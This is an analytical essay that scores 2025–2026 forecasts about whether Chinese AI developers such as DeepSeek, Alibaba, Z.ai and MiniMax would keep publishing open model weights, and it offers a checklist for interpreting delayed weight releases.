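Manifold traders also bet on whether DeepSeek would open-source its next models. On 17 March 2025, they put the chance at 83 per cent for both its next reasoning model and R2, the expected successor to R1, according to the related questions listed beside Manifold's *Did DeepSeek receive unannounced assistance from OpenAI*. By 27 April, the chance for the next reasoning model had fallen to 72 per cent.

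The earlier price was the better forecast. DeepSeek's releases do not explain the fall, because the company launched no new flagship between those dates and its March update of V3 was open. A few traders changing their minds could have caused the drop.

The answer to the question about the next reasoning model is yes, whichever model counts as "next", because DeepSeek published the weights of R1-0528, V3.1, V3.2 and V4. The March price therefore scores (0.83 − 1)² = 0.029 and the April price scores (0.72 − 1)² = 0.078. Both are better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50 per cent. These scores assume the plain meaning of the question. Manifold's ruling could differ if the terms set an early deadline and excluded updates such as R1-0528.

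R2 has no clear outcome, because none of DeepSeek's later flagships carries that name. The same 83 per cent forecast could earn almost any score, depending on how the person running the market deals with a product that never appeared:

| Treatment of the missing R2 | Outcome | Brier score for 83% |
|---|---|---|
| A later open model counts as R2 | Yes | 0.029 |
| No R2 by the deadline counts as a failure to open it | No | 0.689 |
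| The person running the market cancels it | None | None |

The traders held the same view of DeepSeek's policy in all three cases. Their forecast looks excellent in one and terrible in another because the question depended on a product name that outsiders had guessed. Asking about "DeepSeek's next flagship" or adding a rule for how the question resolves if the company renames its models would have avoided the problem.

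### Predictions that Beijing would step in

People who expected the Chinese government to end open releases usually gave no date. In early 2025, ChinaTalk quoted Schneider comparing powerful open models to firearms. He argued that China does not let civilians buy guns, so officials in Beijing would hardly accept a freely available model that let one person shut off a city's electricity. He said the same of Western governments.

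This prediction is conditional, and its condition has probably not been met. According to Webster, American and British government testers in mid-2026 rated recent Chinese models significantly below the top American ones in offensive hacking ability. The lack of a ban therefore doesn't refute Schneider's prediction, but it does count against a stronger view, common after R1, that Beijing would act as soon as Chinese open models were good enough to attract the world's attention.

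Webster suggests two reasons why that stronger view failed. Some observers thought the Communist Party would fear dissidents with uncensored AI. Webster thinks this fear is unlikely to trigger restrictions, because the state already checks internet users' identities and watches the platforms where anyone could reach a large audience. Officials may also have felt less urgency than outsiders expected because Chinese developers trail American ones. A dangerous new capability should therefore appear first in an American model, giving Beijing time to block a matching Chinese release.

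Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) declined to predict Beijing's next moves, concluding that they were harder than ever to anticipate. It divided Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods: light regulation and heavy investment until early 2020, a crackdown on technology companies until late 2022, a looser period in which the government wanted growth, and a fourth that began with DeepSeek's breakthrough. The paper argued that two forces behind these shifts, confidence in Chinese technology and the health of the wider economy, were now moving in opposite directions for the first time since 2017.

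That history gives a crude base rate. One crackdown began in the roughly eight years between 2017 and early 2025, so a forecaster might have started at about 12 per cent for a new one in any year, though a single case can't support a precise estimate. That crackdown affected technology companies in general and had nothing to do with model weights, so the rate for a ban on open releases should be lower, unless there was specific evidence that one was coming.

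Meinhardt and colleagues were similarly cautious in December 2025, writing that state support had helped China's open models but might not last. This was reasonable advice for readers whose plans depended on those models, but it can't be scored as a forecast because it fits both continued support and its withdrawal.

Webster compares the long wait for a clampdown to *Waiting for Godot*, the play in which the awaited visitor never comes. One of his professors had applied the comparison to American scholars who kept asking why China had not become a democracy as it grew richer. These scholars assumed democracy would come, so they treated each year without it as a puzzle rather than as evidence against their theory. Undated predictions of closure have the same weakness, because their supporters can treat every open release as a postponement.

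### Predictions that the releases would continue

Other forecasters expected Chinese labs to keep releasing their weights, and some considered this bad news. In March 2025 the investor Balaji Srinivasan warned of Chinese "AI overproduction", in which many free models would destroy the business of American AI companies. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, shared the warning and called it concerning.

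In *AI #109*, Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with cheap Chinese cars or solar panels, because a country can overproduce solar panels and sell them below cost but can't gain an advantage by making more copies of a mediocre model. He expected customers to keep paying American companies as long as their products were better.

Chinese developers released the flood of open models that Srinivasan predicted, but the collapse of American companies that he expected has not happened so far. Webster described OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 as facing cheaper competition that customers could run and adapt themselves. In December the strongest public models were still closed American ones, so Mowshowitz's condition, that American products stay better, has held.

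In September 2025, Nathan Lambert made the most careful forecast that Chinese labs would keep releasing open models, in the Interconnects article *On China's open source AI trajectory*. He called continued openness the "safe assumption" because the government had adopted open models as a national strategy after companies had already made them successful. He also warned that Beijing could reverse course, as it had when it cracked down on its largest technology companies in 2020, and doubted that even real China experts could make confident predictions.

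Lambert also expected Chinese open models to extend their lead over American ones in both performance and use in 2026 and beyond, barring major changes in Western investment. In December 2026, Chinese models still led in performance. Raschka's figures put Kimi K3.1 Pro 84 days ahead of Amazon's Ergo, but there is no comparable figure for September 2025 to show whether the lead had grown.

In *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (February 2026), Hugging Face also expected Chinese companies to stay with open models, because openness benefited both the companies and the wider community. Hugging Face has an interest in that outcome because it hosts the model downloads. The forecast agrees with what happened over the next ten months, but it gave no date by which it could be judged wrong.

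Company leaders' statements have a mixed record as predictors. Baidu's founder, Robin Li, had dismissed open source as "a kind of IQ tax" and insisted that open models could not beat closed ones. Baidu nevertheless published the weights of Ernie 4.5, then withheld those of Ernie 5.0. A forecast based on Li's stated view would have been wrong about Ernie 4.5 and right about Ernie 5.0. Before R1 made it famous, DeepSeek had committed to opening all its models, and it has so far done so with every flagship.

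### Predictions that open models would fall behind

Another group of forecasters expected open models to matter less, whether or not developers went on publishing them. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, leaves out open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the scenario needed to explain why such models would either disappear or do no harm.

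Kokotajlo replied that a minor lab might release an open equivalent of the scenario's February 2027 model in 2028, but stressed that this was not guaranteed. He thought far stronger closed systems would make it irrelevant by then. His dates imply a lag of 11 to 22 months. R1 and the two leading Kimi models were only two to four months behind when their weights came out, but that comparison covers public models, whereas the scenario follows leading labs' internal models. The forecast can't be scored before the end of 2028.

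Ball returned to the subject in March 2026, a few weeks before V4 proved his first prediction wrong. He told Lambert in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* that he was bullish about open models in the long run but "fairly bearish in the next five years". He now based his argument on cost. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so Ball expected that neither DeepSeek nor even Alibaba could keep up with the American frontier alone, and that the state would have to pool the country's chips, data and talent. He doubted that the state would give away models it had paid for.

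Each step of this argument can fail separately. Lambert doubted the second step, because China's cloud companies would have to give up profitable assets. The first step looks weaker after a year in which Moonshot, a start-up, came within about two months of the best public closed models. If companies can stay that close on their own, the state has less reason to take over and may never have to decide whether to give the models away. But Ball's deadline is 2031, which leaves five years for compute shortages to accumulate.

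Ball and Lambert agreed that the gap between closed American models and open ones would widen. Asked whether he expected this in the near future, Lambert answered "A hundred percent." Since then, the gap on release days has shrunk, while Epoch AI's average gap has grown. Lambert did not name a measure, so scoring his answer requires choosing one.

### The scorecard

| Who | When | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by 5 December 2026 | Verdict |
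|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider | Early 2025 | Beijing will not let open models spread freely once they can do serious damage | None | No ban; condition probably unmet | Too vague to score |
| Srinivasan | March 2025 | China will flood the market with open models and ruin American AI companies | None | Many open models; American companies still lead | Partly right |
| Ball | March 2025 | DeepSeek will stop opening its frontier models | March 2026 | V4 opened in April 2026 | Wrong |
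| Manifold traders | March and April 2025 | DeepSeek will open its next reasoning model (83%, then 72%) | Unclear | Every candidate opened | Right |
| Manifold traders | March 2025 | DeepSeek will open R2 (83%) | Unclear | No flagship of that name | Too vague to score |
| Kokotajlo | 2025 | A minor lab may open an equivalent of a February 2027 model | End of 2028 | – | Not yet due |
| Lambert | September 2025 | Open releases will probably continue, and China's lead among open models will grow | 2026 and beyond | Releases continued; China leads, growth unclear | Partly right |
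| Meinhardt and colleagues | December 2025 | State support for open models may not last | None | No reversal | Too vague to score |
| Hugging Face | February 2026 | Chinese companies will stay with open models | None | Most flagships opened | Too vague to score, but consistent so far |
| Ball | March 2026 | Open models face a bad five years, and Beijing will not fund frontier models to give away | 2031 | – | Not yet due |

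Only two of the ten forecasts have a clear result, one right and one wrong, and both are about DeepSeek. They are hardly independent tests, because both results would have been reversed if DeepSeek's leadership had decided to stop publishing in mid-2025.

### Why the forecasts missed

DeepSeek drew most of the doubt because it was the famous company, but the closures happened at other companies, nearly all at the four large platform companies. Information pointing to the platform companies was available early. The ChinaTalk article that raised questions about DeepSeek's future also explained that Alibaba used its open Qwen models to sell cloud services and API access, whereas DeepSeek had no near-term plan for profit. A company that sells cloud services has more to gain from keeping its best model on its own servers.

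The traders' optimism about DeepSeek would have produced poor forecasts for Alibaba. Alibaba opened three and withheld two of the five flagships it launched after March 2025 that now have settled verdicts. A forecaster who gave each an 83 per cent chance of opening would have scored 0.029 on the three opened models and 0.689 on the two withheld ones. That averages 0.29, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent. The same forecast scored 0.029 on every DeepSeek launch.

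The second weakness was timing. Ball's one-year deadline was too short for DeepSeek, and it's unclear whether any number of years would have been right. A long gap between releases is also hard to interpret. A company may release nothing for months before it starts withholding weights, but DeepSeek did the same before V4 without planning to withhold them. A prediction like Ball's works better with a deadline set in launches ("DeepSeek will withhold one of its next four flagships") than in months, because a delay then postpones the result instead of making it ambiguous.

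Many forecasters also wrongly expected Beijing to be the cause. Webster says Alibaba kept the strongest version of Qwen3.6 closed for business reasons, and ChinaTalk in April 2026 likewise attributed that spring's closed models to the need to earn money. Companies can change such decisions quickly. The Strategist reported from a visit in May 2026 that Moonshot's researchers favoured open models, while its marketing staff wanted the stronger revenue of closed ones. Two months later Moonshot launched K3 and opened it. Alibaba returned to publishing weights with Qwen3.8-Max, and Webster links this change to an attempt to collect a share of revenue from other companies that host the model.

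Those who predicted continuity could also be right for a doubtful reason. Lambert based his case largely on government support for open models. That support was in place when Alibaba withheld Qwen3-Max in September 2025, the month Lambert was writing. Government support may have made open releases more attractive, but it did not oblige a company to publish its best model.

The scorecard also exaggerates how wrong observers were, because bold predictions are easier to find. Ball's prediction is easy to find partly because it was short, striking and precise enough for someone to build a prediction market on it. Far fewer people write down that they expect a company to carry on as before. Suppose that in March 2025, 20 of 100 observers expected DeepSeek to stop releasing its frontier weights within a year, and the other 80 expected it to continue. If half of the first group published their view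 but only a tenth of the second did, the record would contain ten wrong predictions and eight right ones, even though 80 of the 100 observers were right.

If a major developer does stop releasing weights, the bias will run the other way. Journalists will look for people who predicted it, and will credit those who gave undated warnings with foresight, even though those people never risked being wrong. It would be fairer to choose the questions and the forecasters before anyone knows the outcome. Anyone can do this now for Qwen4-Max by asking a fixed list of analysts for the probability that Alibaba will publish the model's weights by 14 February 2027, then scoring every answer.

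## Reading delayed releases

A developer can launch a model later than people expected, or it can publish the weights some time after launch. Only the second kind of delay can turn into withholding, because the 90-day count starts when customers can use the model. Both kinds of delay caused alarm in spring 2026, and most of the models involved now have clear outcomes.

### The alarm of April 2026

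Early that April, AI Productivity's *Chinese AI Labs Are All Withholding Open-Source Models at the Same Time* (2026) listed six models without published weights: Z.ai's GLM-5.1, GLM-5-Turbo and GLM-5V-Turbo, Alibaba's Qwen3.6, MiniMax's M2.7 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro. The article claimed that the companies had all promised, in strikingly similar words, to open their models after more work, but it quoted none of the promises. It suggested that regulators had given the companies the same guidance, that each had separately decided openness no longer benefited them, or, less probably, that officials had told them to stop releasing weights.

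CIW's *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* (2026) called M2.7 MiniMax's first proprietary model and reasoned that shareholders would want the company to stop giving its best work away. MiniMax had listed its shares in Hong Kong in January, and investors valued it at about $38 billion although it had earned only $79 million the previous year.

The developers' announcements were much less alike than AI Productivity claimed. On 20 March, a week before anyone could use GLM-5.1, Z.ai's global head, Zixuan Li, wrote "Don't panic. GLM-5.1 will be open source", according to Sharma's *GLM 5.1* (2026). Z.ai made no such promise for GLM-5-Turbo. It said only that it would use what it had learned in its next open model, as VentureBeat reported in *Z.ai debuts faster, cheaper GLM-5 Turbo model for agents and claws*. Z.ai had not announced open weights for GLM-5V-Turbo either,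 according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5V-Turbo turns design mockups directly into executable front-end code*. In *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.6-Plus to Accelerate Agentic AI Deployment for Enterprises* (2026), Alibaba Cloud promised the public only "selected Qwen3.6 models in developer-friendly sizes". At least three of the six models were therefore not late, since nobody had said they would be open.

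The alarm also came very early. On 5 April, the oldest of the six models had been on sale for three weeks and the newest for three days. The delays still deserved some attention, because Z.ai and MiniMax had usually published their flagship models' weights around launch.

### What became of the six models

| Model | First access | Weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 27 March | 7 April | Opened after 11 days |
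| MiniMax M2.7 | 18 March | 11 or 12 April | Opened after 24 or 25 days, under a tighter licence |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 April | None | Stayed closed; smaller models opened in April, and a later flagship in August |
| GLM-5-Turbo | 15 March | None known | Apparently never opened; GLM-5.1 followed as an open model |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | By 2 April | None known | Apparently never opened; a later open model also handles images and video |
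| MiMo-V2-Pro | About 18 March | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

GLM-5.1's release is the best documented. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that Z.ai created the model's download page on 3 April and made it public on 7 April. VentureBeat's *Is China picking back up the open source AI baton?* confirmed the release that day, under the MIT licence. AI Productivity had reported the expected dates beforehand in *Zhipu AI to Open-Source GLM-5.1 Model Weights on April 6-7* (2026).

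MiniMax released the weights of M2.7 a few days later. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7* dates the original launch to 18 March. NVIDIA dates the release of the weights to 11 April, while CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (2026) gives Sunday 12 April, probably because of the time difference. CIW was wrong about the weights but had a point about the money, since the licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, forbids commercial use without MiniMax's written permission. One user wrote on MiniMax's Hugging Face page that the delay had made them suspect something was coming.

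As it had announced, Alibaba released a model with 35 billion parameters on 16 April and one with 27 billion on 22 April (Qwen, 2026), but it kept Qwen3.6-Plus on its own servers.

Z.ai's two Turbo models are harder to classify. Z.ai had said an open model would benefit from GLM-5-Turbo, and GLM-5.1 was presumably that model, but VentureBeat still described GLM-5-Turbo as proprietary when GLM-5.1 came out. Z.ai's technical report, *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), describes the vision model's design and training in detail, but directs readers to Z.ai's website to use the accompanying tools. Later in the year, Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, a different model from the vision model on sale in April. It accepts text, images and video, and TechNode reported that its weights were on Hugging Face.

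Latent Space (2026), an AI newsletter, covered the launch of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro in its issue for 18–19 March, and VentureBeat listed the model's API price on 7 April. Neither source shows whether Xiaomi later published the weights.

The share that opened within 90 days depends on what one counts:

| Models counted | Opened within 90 days | If MiMo-V2-Pro also opened in time |
|---|---|---|
| All six, taking "Qwen3.6" to mean Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
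| All six, taking "Qwen3.6" to mean any model in the family | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| The four flagships only | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

The last row shows whether labs withheld their frontier models. VentureBeat described GLM-5-Turbo as a narrower commercial offshoot of GLM-5, tuned for software agents. GLM-5V-Turbo specialised in turning images into code, so neither was Z.ai's flagship. Half the flagships on the list were released with open weights, and the only one known to have stayed closed came from the company that had never promised to open it.

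Separate commercial decisions explain these outcomes more simply than a coordinated stop, which fits them badly. Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba all published new weights between 7 and 16 April. *Four Chinese Labs Rewrote the Open-Weights Leaderboard in 18 Days* counts open releases from Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek between 7 and 24 April, which could also mean that officials had imposed a short pause and then lifted it. But Li had promised GLM-5.1 two weeks before the alarm, and a pause wouldn't explain why MiniMax tightened its licence and Z.ai did not. A rule against opening large models would have blocked GLM-5.1, which has 754 billion parameters.

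### How long an ordinary delay lasts

Delays between a model's launch and the release of its weights became common after April. Z.ai repeated the pattern with GLM-5.3. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported on 17 August that the weights would follow two weeks after launch. By 6 September, Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, was on Hugging Face and described the model as open-weights.

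This fills one of the gaps in the release record. With GLM-5.1, M2.7 and GLM-5.3 added, the seven developers usually associated with open models withheld one of their 16 flagships whose release status is settled in 2026, or about 6 per cent. Without those three models, the figure was 8 per cent.

Seven of the 16 arrived without weights on launch day and have known or closely bounded lags. Six of them opened: GLM-5.1, M2.7, GLM-5.3, the two Kimi K3 models and Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen3.6-Plus did not. Counting how many were still closed after a given number of days shows how the meaning of silence changes:

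| Days since first access | Still without weights | Later opened | Stayed closed | Share that stayed closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 13 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 26 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The middle row assumes that Z.ai waited its full two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3's weights. The bottom row is not certain because it rests on a single model, and Baidu released Ernie 4.5's weights after about 105 days. Even so, missing weights in the first two weeks have been weak evidence of closure, while a delay into the fifth week would be longer than any developer that opened a flagship in 2026 has needed.

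By 5 December, the delay in publishing Qwen4-Max's weights had reached 19 days, compared with 25 days for M2.7. It will exceed M2.7's delay on 12 December if Alibaba has still not published the weights.

### The long wait for DeepSeek V4

V4 was late in the other sense, since DeepSeek had not launched it. *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (IEEE ComSoc, 2026) already mentioned an expected DeepSeek rollout on 27 January 2026. Several rivals released new flagships in February, and Recode China AI titled its newsletter about the month *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026). On 3 March, Brand and Lambert wrote in *Latest open artifacts (#19)* (2026) that "all eyes" were still on V4 and that the rumours were accelerating. By mid-April Dataconomy expected the model later that month, and DeepSeek launched it with open weights on 24 April.

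The rumours made the wait for DeepSeek's V4 seem stranger than it was. V4 came out 144 days after V3.2. The earlier gaps between DeepSeek's flagships were 128, 85 and 102 days, so this wait was only 16 days longer than the longest of them.

The Manifold market on a March release, which stood at 78 per cent before falling to 10 per cent by 25 March, did poorly at first. The higher price earns a Brier score of 0.61 and the lower one 0.01. Neither price measured the chance that DeepSeek would keep V4 closed. A forecast that a model will be open by a certain date combines two separate chances:

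P(open by the date) = P(launched by the date) × P(weights out by the date, if launched)

Suppose that on 25 March a forecaster thought DeepSeek had a 10 per cent chance of launching V4 by the end of the month, and a 95 per cent chance of publishing the weights immediately if it did. The chance of an open V4 by the end of March would then be 9.5 per cent. Someone who saw only that figure might think the forecaster expected DeepSeek to withhold the weights, although nearly all the doubt was about the launch date.

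Press reports blamed V4's delay on DeepSeek's hardware. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that the company had delayed an earlier model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, while the government was encouraging developers to use Chinese hardware. The Information later reported that DeepSeek had to rewrite parts of V4's code to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. These reports make a hardware delay of some months plausible, but they don't establish how much of V4's delay the chips caused.

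### Ordinary causes and their signs

**Scarce computing power.** A developer short of chips has to ration its service in ways customers notice. CnTechPost reported that MiniMax limited how fast people could use M2.7 at busy times after its launch. Z.ai deducted three times the normal quota for using GLM-5.1 between 14:00 and 18:00 Beijing time, and gave GLM-5-Turbo to subscribers on its more expensive plans a month before those on the cheapest one.

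A shortage of computing power like this can explain a late launch, but it is a poor explanation for a delay in releasing the weights, since publishing them takes hardly any computing power and lets other companies serve some of the customers. A developer that rations its API for months without releasing the weights is probably protecting its revenue.

Chip shortages could soon make launches much rarer. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres, including those overseas, that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times reported that month in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas Nvidia chips.

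Moonshot launched K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If those are the major releases, the next would be due around January 2027 at the old six-month pace, and no earlier than July 2027 at the slower one. At the slower pace, the lack of a release in spring 2027 would be evidence about Moonshot's chip supply and very little evidence about its openness. The slowdown could still affect openness indirectly, because the company would be more tempted to keep a model exclusive if it had to earn money for a year than if it would be replaced in six months.

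**Moving to Huawei chips.** Training on unfamiliar hardware can fail and delay the launch, as reportedly happened at DeepSeek. Adapting a finished model so that other people can run it on Chinese chips is a smaller job, which a lab can do between the launch and the release of the weights. A sign of this work is a list of hardware partners on the day the weights appear. MiniMax's M2.7 weights came out with support from Huawei Ascend, the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads and Nvidia, among others. That is consistent with several weeks of preparation, though MiniMax did not give this work as the reason for the delay in releasing the weights.

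**More post-training.** Developers can keep training a model after the main run to improve its skills or reduce its dangers. GLM-5.1 was produced this way, and SemiAnalysis found that its configuration file was identical to GLM-5's except for a software version number. Z.ai said it was holding back GLM-5.3's weights for a further safety evaluation. That reason is credible because, according to the model card, the model's hacking skills grew faster than Z.ai had expected and it more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws.

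A developer can easily claim that it is still improving a model, so it helps to check the version it eventually releases. If the work was real, that version should come with new scores, a new version number or an explanation of what changed, such as Moonshot's explanation of how it had weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits.

Z.ai gave GLM-5.1 to its paying subscribers eleven days before publishing the weights. It had a strong reason to find out what they would pay. CnTechPost's *Zhipu open-sources flagship GLM-5.1 model and raises prices* (2026) put Z.ai's 2025 loss at 4.72 billion yuan, more than six times its revenue, and its paying coding customers at over 242,000. Z.ai charged 40 per cent more for text sent to GLM-5.1 than for text sent to GLM-5 but still published the weights, so a price rise is not a reliable sign that a lab will withhold its weights.

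Of these causes, exclusivity is the hardest to distinguish from the start of a closure, because the motive is the same and a developer that profits from two weeks of exclusivity may extend it to three months. The difference is whether the developer has committed to a date for releasing the weights.

### A checklist for the next delay

1. **Is the API already on sale?** If it isn't, the model is merely unlaunched, as V4 was until 24 April. If it is, count the days from first access.
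2. **Is there a public promise with a date?** The promise should come from the developer and name the exact model. A promise to open "Qwen3.6 models" told nobody that Qwen3.6-Plus would be among them.
3. **Has an earlier promise lapsed?** A few days' slip means little. A second missed date, or a new statement that no longer names the flagship, would be more worrying. None of the dated promises traced here clearly lapsed, so the strength of this sign is untested.
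4. **Have smaller siblings come out while the flagship has not?** People often take such releases as reassurance, but in April they were the better clue to closure. Alibaba had begun the Qwen3.5 series in February by opening a model with 397 billion parameters. The largest Qwen3.6 model it had opened by 22 April had 35 billion.

| Question | GLM-5.1 | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.6-Plus | Qwen4-Max on 5 December |
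|---|---|---|---|---|
| API on sale? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promise for this model? | Yes, with a date by early April | Yes, for the following week | No | No |
| Promise lapsed? | No | No | None to lapse | None to lapse |
| Open weights promised only for smaller models? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Opened | Opened | Stayed closed | Undecided |

Qwen4-Max matches Qwen3.6-Plus on every line, which is a reason to put the chance of withholding well above the 6 per cent base rate. But the table has only three settled cases, two of them from Alibaba, and that is too few to treat the model as closed.

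## Reading closed flagships

When a company launches its best model without weights, forecasters can learn little from the launch unless they compare it with the company's earlier releases. ByteDance withheld the weights of all its known flagships in 2025, so forecasters would learn almost nothing from another closed one. DeepSeek has released the weights of seven flagships in a row, so a single closed one would be important news. Alibaba's closed flagships are harder to interpret because the company switched between open and closed flagships five times between January 2025 and August 2026.

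### Alibaba's flagships in order

Alibaba calls its largest and most capable tier of models Max. Its flagship has not always been a Max model, and much of the confusion about the company's policy comes from equating the two.

| Flagship | First access | Max tier? | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Yes | None |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | No | Around launch |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Yes | None |
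| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | No | Around launch |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2 April 2026 | No | None |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Between April and July 2026 | Yes | None known |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | Yes | 13 August 2026 |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Yes | None by 5 December |

Alibaba was already keeping its top tier closed when DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese open models famous. It launched Qwen2.5-Max in late January 2025, within days of R1, and claimed that it outperformed DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Primers • Alibaba Qwen 2.5* notes that nobody could download the model. The Qwen3 models that followed were open. In July 2025 Alibaba updated the largest of them, and VentureBeat reported that the new version beat Moonshot's Kimi K2 in one comparison. Two months later Alibaba launched the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max and kept it closed.

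In spring 2026, Alibaba withheld the weights of more than its flagship model. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) counts three closed models that Alibaba released in three days: an image generator, Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni, which also handles sound and video. Alibaba had published the weights of the previous Omni model. It had also published the weights of versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its video generator, Wan, but sold versions 2.5 to 2.7 only as a service. More than 100 developers backed a request on GitHub for the Wan 2.5 weights, without success.

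Alibaba has gone back and forth on opening the weights of its major models. It released Qwen2.5-Max without open weights eight months before Qwen3-Max, then opened Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Jordamøn was therefore wrong to call Qwen3-Max the company's first major model without open weights, and to write that every frontier release since then had been available only through the API. These errors make Alibaba's record look like a steady retreat from openness.

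However, there were signs of a real dispute inside Alibaba. According to *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine*, a newsletter article based on talks with investors and lab staff, the head of the Qwen team, Lin Junyang, left after clashing with Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. Wu wanted to make more money from AI, while Lin was said to believe firmly in open models. A forecaster who heard this in April would reasonably have expected more closed models. The next flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, was closed, but the one after that was open.

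*Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes Qwen3.7-Max as proprietary and as one of the strongest models built in China. Adding it and Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to the 2026 count raises the base rate of withheld flagships from 6 to 11 per cent for the seven developers usually associated with open models. Of their 18 flagships, 2 were withheld, both by Alibaba.

The reversal began on 19 July 2026, when Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 and said it would be open. Quartz (2026) noted that Alibaba had never opened a model this large (2.4 trillion parameters). The downloadable version could not process images, and its licence restricted some large businesses, but outsiders could now run a Max model on their own machines.

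Accounts seem to conflict on how unusual it was for Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Lv, writing for the Chinese business news service Yicai in August, called Qwen3.8-Max the first Max model Alibaba had opened. In November, Stan wrote in The Next Web that Qwen4-Max was closed "unlike earlier Qwen flagships". Yicai is right about the Max tier, and *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* confirms it. The Next Web's statement is true of Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, but false of the other four flagships in the table. Closing Qwen4-Max was a change from the model immediately before it, but Alibaba had kept most of its Max models closed.

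### Qwen4-Max since its launch

In its launch post, Alibaba promised open weights only for smaller Qwen4 models. A Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), described the same plan. Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, added that Alibaba was opening a plugin that helps the model deliver early drafts of long tasks. The plugin works with Qwen4-Max but contains none of its weights.

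Alibaba had another chance to mention the weights on 19 November, when it published its quarterly results. *阿里2027财年第二季度财报* (杨, 2026), a summary of those results, praises Qwen4-Max's performance but does not mention releasing its weights. Companies don't usually announce model downloads in financial results, so the omission adds little evidence.

The release of 4 December is better evidence. 凤凰网's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first open model of the Qwen4 generation, which can run in 18 gigabytes of memory. It has 35 billion parameters, compared with 2.4 trillion in the main part of Qwen4-Max. That day, the recent activity on Qwen's Hugging Face page showed only this model.

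The order of release resembles that of Qwen3.6, whose flagship stayed closed. Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April and released the weights of a 35-billion-parameter model 14 days later. This time the gap was 18 days and the open model was the same size. But with Qwen3.8, Alibaba published the flagship's weights first, on 13 August. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) dates the release of the smaller model's weights to the following day.

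Alibaba's 90 days end on 14 February 2027 if counted from the full launch, or on 9 February if counted from the limited preview that TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026) reported on 11 November. A bet on the question should state which deadline it uses.

Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed even though it was not far ahead of other models. It came first on four of the 16 benchmarks in the launch post and trailed Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 on the rest. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 it scored 48.5, according to Stan, while Kimi K3.1, which customers could already download, scored 67.2.

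There is also little sign that Alibaba withheld the weights because the model was dangerous. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data meant to improve the model's skill at cyberattacks and trained it not to help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Moonshot also weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to attack software, and then released its weights. Such work is at least as useful to a company preparing to release a model's weights as to one planning to withhold them.

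### Why Alibaba changed course in July

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, Xi Jinping spoke in favour of openness at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, and Alibaba promised to open Qwen3.8 on 19 July. Either the launch or the speech could have prompted Alibaba's promise.

The Strategist considered Xi's speech the likely cause, but offered only the timing as evidence. The speech came too late to affect how Alibaba built the model. It could have affected the promise, which required only a decision, and Alibaba may have known in advance what Xi would say. But the same article argues that Xi did not specifically endorse open models, and it quotes a conference statement asking governments to respect companies' "independent choices". If the speech persuaded Alibaba, the effect lasted for only one flagship, since four months later the company launched the next one without releasing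 its weights.

There is more evidence for competition from Moonshot as an explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that K3 had attracted more attention than any model since R1 and that Alibaba claimed to beat K3 on key benchmarks. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the preview as a direct challenge to K3. A closed Qwen would have had to compete with an open model of similar quality, which customers could run themselves or buy from the cheapest host.

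*Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* had described this pressure three months earlier. It argues that two leading labs would both close their models and charge more, but that with three or more, one can always gain by opening its model and taking customers from the others. As long as one strong lab stays open, the rest can't close permanently. The number of labs matters less than the article suggests, since one of two labs could also undercut the other. The important point is that a good open model limits the price of every closed one.

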